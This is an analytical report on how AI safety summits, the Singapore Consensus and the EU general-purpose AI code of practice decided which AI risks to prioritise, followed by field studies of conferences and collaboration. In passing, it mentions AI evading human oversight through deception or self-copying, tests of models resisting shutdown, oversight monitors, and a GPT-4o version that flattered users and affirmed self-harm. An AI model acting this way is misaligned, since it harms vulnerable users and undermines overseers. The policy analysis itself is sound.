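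| Topics | Misuse, leaps in capability, loss of control, harm to society | Similar risks, plus benefits and access | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Seven themes, one of them safe and trusted AI |
| Risks in the main text | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, bias | Weapons, AI that evades human oversight | Digital divides, market concentration, false information | Mostly general wording on security and trust |
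| Did not sign | No country that attended | China (ministers' statement) | United States, Britain | None of the United States, Britain or China |
| What followed | Safety institutes, an international scientific report | Company commitments, a network of institutes | A $400 million fund for public-interest AI | Voluntary sharing of tools and practices |

### Bletchley Park's objectives and scope

The British government fixed the purpose of its summit early. On 4 September 2023, in the week when it began formal talks with other countries and AI companies, it published five objectives:

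- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI
- a process for continuing international cooperation
- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- subjects for joint research, including ways to test what AI models can do
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world

The UK government said its objectives for the summit built on early consultation, and mentioned a roundtable with civil society groups the week before. But most outside groups gave their views only after the objectives were public.

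Three weeks later, the UK government set out the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of guidance pages. The pages define AI safety broadly, as preventing physical, psychological or economic harm, but say the summit would focus on two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national policy and existing international bodies.

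Its reason was that bodies such as the OECD and the G7 were already working on those subjects. That is a fair argument for keeping a two-day meeting short, but it suited members of those bodies better than other guests. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. If Kenya's government had worried most about job losses, the guidance would have directed it to domestic policy or to international bodies it did not belong to.

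The programme that the UK government published on 16 October was somewhat wider than the guidance. Four of its eight roundtables were about risk. Three of these covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, subjects that the guidance had mostly assigned to other forums. The other four roundtables covered what AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

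The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. These were also the subjects of the first three roundtables. The participants may have believed this before they came, and the host also wrote the summary. It does record that they disagreed about which risks should come first and that many wanted to tackle present harms at the same time.

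Guests could also push back inside a session by using the host's vocabulary against its framing, although the host had chosen the topic. According to the chairs' conclusions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, found that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models did not present an existential risk, although future ones might.

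### The open letter and the guest list

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Britain's Trades Union Congress coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and complained that it gave too much attention to speculative risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The full letter, reproduced by nen.press, gives examples of harm that people already suffer, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly assessed for a loan because of their postcode.

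The many signatories included Amnesty International, several British unions and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Sunak had already defended the summit's focus in a speech, saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk at present, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised.

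The day after the letter, the UK government published its guest list. Apart from Britain itself, it names 27 governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 bodies from industry. That makes

27 + 7 + 46 + 40 = 120,

so industry had a third of the entries and academia and civil society had more. Measured this way, large technology companies did not dominate the summit. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, as UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found, but some of the 40 were trade groups and small research organisations.

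The complaint about workers holds up much better, because the list contains no trade union. Limited space doesn't fully explain the omission. A month before the summit, Clifford, an investor and one of Sunak's two summit representatives, said the venue was small and there would be about 100 attendees, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people eventually attended. Even if the two figures counted people differently, one union representative would have been a small addition.

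Some of the letter's signatories were also on the summit's guest list, including Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was also invited. The Partnership on AI, another guest, praised the "remarkable civil society contingent" at Bletchley. But according to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in London for the summit met at the British Library instead, because they were not on the list.

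The letter's charge about companies best fits the summit's second day. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford told MPs that day two had a separate invitation list. It included nine AI developers: seven that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. They met a small group of governments and agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement was one of the summit's most concrete results, and it came from a much narrower group than the published guest list.

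### Whether consultation changed the programme

The UK government defended itself by saying it had consulted widely. The day after the letter, it published a summary of its engagement before the summit. The summary does not mention the letter. It covers 24 events with hundreds of participants, and the partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. A week after the summit, an MP told Emran Mian, a senior official, that some organisations had felt left out. He replied that the division between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk had been "massively oversold".

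Participants in the consultation raised deepfakes, fraud, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons, as well as standards, open-source models and the cost of regulation to small firms. The government says that they broadly agreed with the summit's choice of risks, but also that the organisers did not try to find out whether participants shared a single position. A view in the summary could have come from many people or only one, so the summary doesn't show whether most participants would have chosen a different programme.

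The pre-summit events were unlikely to have had a large effect on the programme, which was published on 16 October. The Turing Institute held its event on 11 October and the British Academy on 12 October, only days before publication. TechUK's event on 17 October and the Royal Society's on 25 October came afterwards. The log on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) shows no later update, and the eight roundtables took place under almost the same descriptions as those published.

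The description of the society roundtable did change, but in the opposite direction from what critics wanted. The published programme lists bias among the topics, while the description in the chairs' summaries omits it. This probably had little practical effect, since Clifford told MPs that one roundtable opened with a presentation on bias and social harms. The presentation included an example of a model giving less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class.

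The consultation may have had an earlier effect by helping to create the society roundtable. The September guidance emphasised misuse and loss of control, and by mid-October the programme included a separate session on society. But the organisers could equally have planned that session from the start.

Another possible effect is the scientific report that the summit commissioned. The government's summary mentions a need for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risks, which closely matches what the report was meant to provide. But Sunak had already proposed such a report on 26 October, five days before the summary appeared. The government may have taken the idea from participants or picked out comments that supported a decision it had already made.

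### From the summit to research

The summit's best-known contribution to research is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their dangers. Sunak announced the British one shortly before the summit, and the American government announced its own during the same week. Much of the British work had started earlier, because the institute grew out of a government taskforce. The entrepreneur Ian Hogarth had joined the taskforce as chair about six months before the hearing, and three leading companies had agreed over the summer to give it access to their models.

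Some of the money also predated the summit. Sunak said in October that Britain had already invested £100 million in the taskforce. Mian told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade. The summit probably helped secure the longer commitment, but it can't explain why Britain began the work.

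The research also influenced the summit. According to Mian, each roundtable opened with the taskforce's early findings, although much of that work had not yet been peer-reviewed. The host's own researchers thus supplied both the institute's first agenda and some of the evidence that guests discussed.

When the government launched the institute, it promised that the institute would examine all risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Testing concentrated on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, the ability of AI systems to act on their own and the strength of their safeguards, though the institute also had a programme on AI's effects on society. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had elected a Labour government since the launch,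 so the 2023 guest list is a poor explanation for this narrowing.

The *International AI Safety Report* also grew out of Bletchley. Clifford told MPs that each of the 28 countries there would nominate experts, mostly academics, to an advisory panel, and that the organisers had asked for people without large commercial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead the panel and set the agenda, with a small secretariat in the British technology department. A separate group of academics would write the report, which would make no policy recommendations but could identify research priorities.

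However, Britain alone appointed the chair, Bengio. Mian said the taskforce had come to know him through its advisory board. Bengio was also one of eight experts who reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the summit. His scientific standing would have made him a strong candidate anyway, but he reached the position with the most control over the report's agenda through the host's own network.

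The report was nevertheless broader than the summit's scope rule. Its interim version, published in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, dealt with general-purpose AI and covered bias, job losses, market concentration and environmental damage as well as weapons and loss of control. The wider panel may have brought in those subjects. Alternatively, the breadth may come from the report's purpose, because scientists reviewing a whole literature normally cover more than diplomats who have two days to agree on a statement.

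### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Seoul is the most informative comparison because the host changed much more than the list of governments attending. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the same 28 participants came, counting the EU but not Britain, the first host. That is nearly right, although Mexico and New Zealand signed the Seoul ministers' statement and had not signed at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) mentions only "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society, who could have been different people from those at Bletchley.

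Almost the same governments attended, but the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the aims. The original risks stayed on the agenda, and the text about them became more specific. The ministers named AI that could help make chemical or biological weapons and AI that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

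New research funding accompanied these changes. In Seoul, Britain announced £8.5 million for work on protecting society's institutions and infrastructure from AI risks. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes, and the resulting network met in San Francisco in November 2024. It chose AI-generated content, including deepfakes, as one of its first subjects, although deepfakes were not one of Bletchley's two main categories of risk. Members and funders committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content.

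The Paris summit moved much further from the first one. Clifford had told MPs that Britain pitched the next two summits as safety summits and that the hosts agreed on that basis, although they would decide the focus. France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave it separate tracks on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. Unions now had a place, and Scoop's *AI Action Summit* reports a speech by Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation, which had co-signed the 2023 letter.

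The Paris statement covered access to AI, its energy use, its effects on work, and market concentration. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The British minister Twycross (2025) later wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The two countries therefore had partly opposite reasons for not signing, since Britain wanted more about danger and the United States wanted less.

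India's AI Impact Summit continued in the French direction. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while the others covered subjects such as skills, access to computing power and science. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the summit's voluntary declaration. Broad participation and general wording seem to have made signing easier, so the signatures are weaker evidence of shared priorities.

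### Guest lists, hosts and elections

The summit series is good evidence that hosts strongly influence the topics. Velasco and colleagues agree, noting that each summit's focus largely followed its host's national priorities. The Seoul summit suggests that a host can widen the agenda without inviting many new governments. France dropped "safety" from its summit's title even though it had accepted the summit as part of a series about safety.

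The effect of the guests is much harder to isolate, because the same organisers usually chose both the guests and the topics. France wanted to discuss the future of work, so it had a reason to invite unions. The unions may have influenced what was said about jobs at the summit, but their presence cannot explain why the subject was on the programme.

The two days at Bletchley give the clearest comparison because the host, the political situation and the technology were the same. On the first day, a broad group including China discussed both extreme risks and harm to society. On the second, companies and what Clifford called "like-minded" governments agreed on testing for national security. Clifford said the organisers had decided early on that it would not be appropriate to discuss such intrusive testing with China. They had therefore chosen the subject first and then invited the people who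 could discuss it.

Elections also complicate the comparison between summits. In 2023, Labour was in opposition, and some in the party felt shut out of discussions about Bletchley, according to PoliticsHome. By the Paris summit, it was in government. The United States signed at Bletchley under Joe Biden but, under Donald Trump, refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed the New Delhi text. It attended all three summits, so invitations can't explain those changes. The new president is an obvious explanation for the first reversal, and the wording of the texts is a plausible one for the second.

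Commercial interests changed as well. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which gave him a reason to focus the summit on safety. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote about €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, and India also courted investors. A host that wants companies to build data centres has an incentive to talk about growth, regardless of who attends. There are only four summits, and at least four possible causes changed between them: the host, the guests, the governments in power and the commercial stakes. We cannot determine how much each contributed from the final texts alone.

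Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* notes that the organisers kept journalists out of the Bletchley roundtables, and the published conclusions don't record who argued for which point. With dated drafts of the conclusions and a list of attendees for each room, researchers could better judge whether Schaake's session moved towards democracy and human rights because of its guests, its chair or its assigned topic.

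### Proposals for choosing guests and topics

Critics at Bletchley mostly wanted the organisers to invite more people. The letter asked for an "equal seat at the table" for communities exposed to harm from AI. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, who attended, told Computer Weekly that future summits should include more unions, workers and ordinary people, and more people from poorer countries. These proposals would bring in missing knowledge, but a host could accept all of them and still write the programme alone.

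A month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues instead proposed dividing the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover governance of the most advanced AI. A core group of governments would take part, selected by published criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent and authority over leading developers. Big AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and admit a wider range of countries, chosen by the host, the core group or both.

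The two tracks would also have separate agendas. A steering committee of Track 1 members would set the Track 1 agenda through a multi-year roadmap, and each host would set the Track 2 agenda. The committee would consult experts, and the previous, current and next hosts would work together. The host would keep the final say over what its summit produced. One weakness of the present system is that a single government can drop a subject between summits, and this arrangement would make that harder.

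It would also give a small group more power over the subjects on its track. The memo lists 15 countries and the EU as possible members. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all signed at Bletchley. The memo warns that a selective membership could let a few powerful countries dominate, and offers the second track partly as a remedy. But the second track would have less influence over the governance of advanced AI, so a country that feared losing jobs to such systems could still be excluded from the track with more influence over them.

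The memo's authors were close to the summits. They included Bengio and two Google DeepMind employees, and organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the memo. These people had useful experience, and the memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. But observer status for leading companies would directly benefit Google DeepMind, and a continued focus on advanced AI would preserve the series that several authors had helped to build. The proposed core group also includes France and India, which moved the summits away from that focus when they hosted.

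## What successive drafts reveal about how risks enter and leave a list

Two texts on general-purpose AI have been published in several versions, some of which give reasons for the changes. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, came out in 2025, and a revised edition followed in 2026. The European Union's code of practice, which describes how AI companies can comply with EU law, went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025. A place on the Singapore list may attract research money, whereas companies that sign the EU code agree to assess every risk on the code's main list.

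### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 meeting lasted two days in May. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the writers updated the 2025 edition with proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent agendas. They sent the text to the steering committee and all participants, more than 100 people from 13 countries. After several rounds of written and spoken comments, they published it in July.

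The committee of eight that wrote the 2025 draft put some of its members' own ideas in it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on AI systems that engineers could guarantee to be safe, and cites a paper that committee members Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped write. It also recommends Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate whether another system's planned action is unsafe and block it if so. Two chapters mention work by Tegmark's group at MIT on how weaker systems could oversee stronger ones. These scientists are prominent, and another committee might have cited them too, but a participant who thought their work overrated would have had to argue for taking the ideas out.

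Both editions cover only technical research on general-purpose AI. They exclude research on AI policy, and the 2026 edition also names self-driving cars as an example of the narrow systems it excludes. The rule against policy research became harder to defend in 2026, because that edition concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless companies had stronger incentives to use them. On sexual abuse images, it called the science "comparatively mature" and attributed the delay to standardisation and adoption. Finding out which incentives work is largely a matter for policy research, so the rule excluded much of the work that this diagnosis called for. The 2026 edition partly got around the rule by recommending studies of why companies fail to apply the safeguards they already have.

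### What the second edition raised

The most visible change in 2026 was that societal resilience became a fourth pillar, beside risk assessment, development and control. It covers ways for society to detect, withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. In 2025 it had a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control.

Part of the new resilience pillar is older material. Ecosystem monitoring, which includes tracing where AI-generated images and altered models come from, was a section of the control chapter in 2025 and opens the resilience chapter in 2026. Judging by the tables of contents, monitoring and resilience together grew less than the promotion to a pillar suggests, from about 3 of 29 pages to 6 of 42, or from roughly 10% to 14%.

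The writers justify the change by pointing to growing numbers of incidents, which in their view show that prevention alone is not enough. They also estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and they note that users can remove the safeguards. If nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release, preparing for its misuse makes sense even before the first serious incident. Britain had already announced funding for this kind of research at the Seoul summit in 2024.

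The chapter on risk assessment opens with four developments since the first meeting, supported by different kinds of evidence. For cyberattacks, it cites Anthropic's report that someone misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks in 2025, and says that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much more capable. For biological weapons, it cites no attack, only that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse.

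The other two developments mainly concern harm that has already happened. The writers report a large increase in "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and in AI-generated sexual abuse material. They cite estimates that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, and that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes. The rise means about 261 times as many videos, but the starting number may have been very low, so the survey of children gives a better idea of the scale. The writers want better filters for training data and safeguards that survive later changes to a model.

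On psychological harm, they write that language models have played a part in suicides and have supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. In one example from April 2025, the month of the first Singapore meeting, OpenAI's tests missed how strongly a version of its GPT-4o model flattered users. The model affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The 2025 edition had described chatbots that pander to their users, but only as a flaw in how developers specify what they want. A year later, the writers treated the same behaviour as a danger to health and recommended broad testing before release to find risks that developers do not know about.

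### New incidents or new people

Incidents could explain these additions, but so could a change in who attended. Neither edition breaks down its participants, so the figures here come from comparing the names in the two published lists. The 2026 edition names 94 contributors besides the steering committee, the writers and the secretariat, and only 19 of them (about 20%) were on the 2025 list. Turnover was much lower among those in charge. Twelve of the 14 steering committee members and five of the seven writing coordinators had taken part in 2025.

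Specialists among the newcomers are unlikely to explain the new attention to sexual images and suicide, because no child-protection charity or mental-health organisation appears as an employer on either list. But employers are only a rough guide to what people care about, and a computer scientist may well have pressed for either subject.

The mix of companies also changed. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI went from 11 people on the 2025 list to six on the 2026 list, while Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei went from none to four. The safety of open-weight models became one of the three research priorities that the executive summary calls critical. Alibaba and Meta have both published many such models, and a text written to please them would probably have said little about the dangers.

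Incidents also explain why some subjects did not rise. The 2025 edition listed nine effects of AI that researchers should study in the real world, including deepfakes, mental health, jobs, inequality and misinformation. The 2026 edition repeats all nine in the same order. But its new note for policymakers sorts the priorities into seven areas, with one on child safety and image-based abuse, another on mental health, and none on jobs, inequality or misinformation. Deepfakes and chatbot conversations had produced identifiable victims, while job losses spread slowly through an economy and people don't report them as incidents. If writers update a list mainly in response to incidents, they will tend to favour harms that occur as distinct events, regardless of how much total damage those harms do.

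Someone also has to notice the incidents, and a committee that relies on the news can learn of them late. The 2026 edition cites a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered the subject.

Two changes don't fit the incident explanation so well. The first is an added statement that research on AI's effects should consider people it usually overlooks, including an estimated 6.8 billion who do not use generative AI. No incident prompted this, but the United Nations Development Programme was on the list for the first time, and someone from there might have asked for it. The second is a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. The organisers say it meets a "pertinent need from the industry", because doubts about agents' reliability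 were slowing their adoption. Leading developers also supplied some of its contents, so the companies' interest is at least as good an explanation for the report as any harm.

### Changes that nobody explained

The writers explained what they added but not everything they removed. The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, in which AI systems permanently escape human direction. Some thought it implausible within several years and others thought it likely. The corresponding section of the 2026 edition omits this disagreement, and someone who read only that edition would not learn that experts had been so divided. The section still states that current systems lack the ability, and that assessing the risk is more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. But it adds "credible fears in the scientific community" that AI systems may soon spread through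 computer networks like an invasive species. The writers had new evidence, including tests of whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves, and opinion may have shifted.

The 2026 edition also dropped the section on metrology, the science of measurement. In 2025, that section called for more precise and repeatable tests of AI risk. The 2026 edition still covers some of the same problems under benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. The change may only have been a reorganization, but a funder searching the list for measurement research would still find less to cite.

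A small mistake shows that text can pass from one edition to the next without close attention. In the 2025 edition, a passage on safety arguments referred readers to section 1.6 for more on how an AI system interacts with the outside world, but that subject was in section 1.4. The 2026 edition repeats the passage and the reference, although its first chapter now ends at section 1.5. More than 100 people had the chance to comment on each edition. A wrong cross-reference is weak evidence about a research agenda, but if reviewers read inherited passages this lightly, an outdated priority could survive for the same reason.

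### From six systemic risks to four

The EU's drafters published more of their reasoning, because each new draft of the code came with notes on what had changed. The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact, for example by harming public health or fundamental rights. The drafters had to decide which risks fit that definition.

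The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 experts to write the code, partly for their independence and lack of financial interests. The chairs included Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who had led the roundtable on society at Bletchley Park. The European Office of Cyprus's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, a copy of the Commission's announcement, mentions nearly 1,000 stakeholders in the code's plenary. They could join four working groups and comment on each draft.

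Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and colleagues published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November. It listed six systemic risks, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general-purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The same experts published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

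| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
| AI that automates AI research | Main list | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | No separate entry |
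| Manipulation | Main list | Main list, with elections as an example | Main list, without that example | Main list |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list, if illegal | Secondary list | Not on the main list |

The drafters removed discrimination from the main list in stages. In the second draft, they limited it to illegal discrimination, excluded intentional misuse and added that the category did not cover lawful free expression. In the third, they moved it to a list of other risks that companies might consider, along with privacy and sexual abuse images. But "discriminatory bias" was still among the model tendencies that could give rise to a systemic risk.

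The description of manipulation also changed, with less explanation. In the second draft, the examples were large-scale election interference and distorted public debate. The third draft defined manipulation as distorting people's decisions, particularly over repeated exchanges with an AI, and the examples became fraud and the manipulation of important decision-makers. Democratic processes appeared on the secondary list. In the accompanying note, the drafters wrote only that they had "refined and expanded" the descriptions.

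### The argument over discrimination

In the third draft, the drafters said they had narrowed the main list to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with them better. This argument is reasonable, because an older hiring program can reject women just as unfairly as the most advanced model can. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final safety chapter, keeps this division by covering providers of advanced models but not AI systems built with them.

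Digital rights groups disagreed. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued that the drafters had read the Act's definition too narrowly by requiring that a model's advanced capabilities directly cause a risk. Although the definition supported the drafters' reading, CDT pointed out that the Act's introductory text, which explains how to read the law, names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks in question.

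The second draft contains a practical argument for keeping discrimination on the list of risks. Many companies may build products on one model, so a bias in the model can spread to all of those products. Laws on hiring apply to the employer who uses such a product, but the employer can't retrain the model. A duty on the model's developer would have addressed the bias at its source. The drafters' reference to other laws doesn't fully answer this argument.

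Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that, after the move to the secondary list, outside assessors would look only at the risks that the companies themselves had identified. Companies could also argue that they need not share information about optional risks they had not selected.

The drafters dropped discrimination from the list between December and March because they applied one of their criteria, a link to advanced capabilities, more strictly. The second draft already listed that criterion and still included discrimination. The same 13 people signed all three drafts, and nothing suggests that discrimination by AI declined over that period, so neither a change of drafters nor a change in incidents explains the removal. The notes don't record who persuaded the drafters to be stricter.

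### Whether the companies had privileged access

The companies that build the models had an interest in a shorter list, and they had more contact with the drafters than most participants did. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions a separate workshop for them on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Later drafts list more workshops for these companies, led by the chairs. Campaigners who monitor lobbying argued that this gave the companies privileged access.

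The drafters describe the provider workshops as one channel among several, alongside the working groups, surveys open to all participants, and meetings with EU governments and members of the European Parliament. They also stress their own independence. The companies knew best whether a proposed test was feasible. That justifies asking them how to test for a risk, but it is a weaker reason to consult them separately on which risks belong on the list.

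The companies also had leverage that did not depend on workshops. The code was voluntary, and several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version, according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary on the third draft by the law firm Slaughter and May. A code without their signatures would have achieved little. Their leverage was limited because the Commission could impose common rules if the code failed, but the drafters still had good reason to want them to sign.

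Some changes in the third draft clearly reduced the code's demands on companies. The drafters dropped the numerical indicators of compliance. They also required companies to publish their safety reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk, although they noted that publishing them was already common in the industry. No published draft links companies to the removal of discrimination from the list. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected that the third draft included risks defined outside "an established scientific consensus" and weakened the encouragement to share test results.

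The Commission may also have influenced the list. In the second draft, the AI Office inserted a note that the list might belong in its own guidelines, since the meaning of systemic risk has to be the same for every company, including those that do not sign. The drafters therefore knew that the office that had appointed them was considering taking over the list. That could have made them more cautious about reading the law broadly, even if no company had complained.

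### A thousand participants and 13 drafters

Wide participation changed parts of the code. After participants complained that "loss of human oversight" was less clear than "loss of control", the drafters restored the older name. Others worried that EU rules protecting whistleblowers did not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees, and the drafters added a modest ban on retaliation. In both cases, participants proposed a fix to something already in the text.

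They had less success in keeping an entire risk on the list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) belonged to three of the four working groups, including the one on risk assessment. Membership let it object but gave it no vote on the list, and it still ended up protesting from outside that the third draft had made fundamental rights "optional".

Time was also short. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and they sent 354 submissions. The second draft appeared three weeks after the deadline, so the drafters would have had to deal with

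354 / 21 ≈ 17

submissions a day while also rewriting the text. They admitted that they had concentrated on clarifications and that some passages were unchanged only because they had not got to them. For this reason, an unchanged passage in a draft is poor evidence that the drafters had considered the objections and rejected them. Inviting another thousand people would have made this worse.

The Singapore text had even fewer safeguards against a small group's preferences. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Future of Life Institute and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI together supplied five of the seven writing coordinators and all seven members of the secretariat. Each also had a seat on the steering committee. The organisers call the Consensus a living document and welcome views from other researchers, but they have not published the comments they received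 or their replies.

A thousand people can't write a coherent text together, so a smaller group has to draft it. The 13 EU drafters, who had no financial stake, may also have resisted commercial pressure better than a vote of all participants would have. But broad membership can't make a list representative if a few people choose its categories and nobody can check how they treated the objections. Publishing the submissions would help most. A researcher with the 336 comments on the second draft of the EU code could count who wanted discrimination removed and who wanted it kept, and read their reasons.

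## Field studies of whether meetings change what researchers work on

A closed meeting can put a risk on a list without changing anyone's research. Attendees are usually interested in the subject already, so it is hard to compare them fairly with non-attendees. In a few cases, however, a storm or a random draw determined who met whom, which allows a fairer comparison. None of those meetings was about AI, and the studies mostly count joint papers and grant applications, which only roughly indicate what people work on.

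### A cancelled conference

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the already published programme to identify who would have met. They compared how often people on the 2012 programme later wrote papers together with the same figure for the three previous years. They then subtracted the change over the same period at a similar conference in the Midwest, which had taken place as usual that April. The data cover 17,467 academics. To exclude work already under way, they counted working papers only from a year after each conference and journal articles only from about two years after.

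About 15.6% of participants went on to write with another participant. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The drop was clear only for co-authors from different institutions, who have fewer other chances to meet. The storm also stopped the job interviews universities hold there, which could have affected later collaboration. But the share of candidates who found academic jobs that year was the same as in the years before and after.

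People who missed the conference published about as many papers as they otherwise would have. They seem to have found other co-authors instead, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Campos and colleagues separated pairs of researchers by conference theme but did not measure changes of topic. The conference's cancellation roughly halved the chance of writing with someone who had presented under the same theme. This suggests that the conference mainly connected people who already studied similar things, rather than drawing them into new subjects. The evidence is not strong, because the effect was smaller and not statistically significant among the people most likely to have attended.

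Conferences that took place also seem to have loosened cliques, because people's new co-authors were less likely to have written with their old ones.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment that Harvard Medical School ran in early 2012, when it offered up to $800,000 for new uses of medical imaging. To apply, researchers had to attend one of three evening events. About 400 participants were randomly assigned to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of each other's ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters, so the room assignment changed only whom they met face to face.

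Among pairs who attended on the same evening, 0.16% of those in different rooms applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of those in the same room. The same-room rate is 75% higher, but it represents only 19 pairs, about 11 of which would have applied together anyway. The difference is significant at the 5% or the 10% level, depending on the statistical model.

Pairs who had already published together were almost 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room. Sharing a room also mostly helped people with similar interests. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms.

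*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of whether a meeting changes what researchers study, because it tracked the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Librarians and computer programs label medical papers with standard keywords. The researchers counted how often keywords from one scientist's earlier work appeared for the first time in the other's later work. Electronic badges had recorded who talked to whom, but they worked for only 306 people.

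On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on joint papers, citations or the keywords that passed from one scientist to the other. Those keywords made up about 3.7% of a pair's later keywords, and sharing a room added about 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

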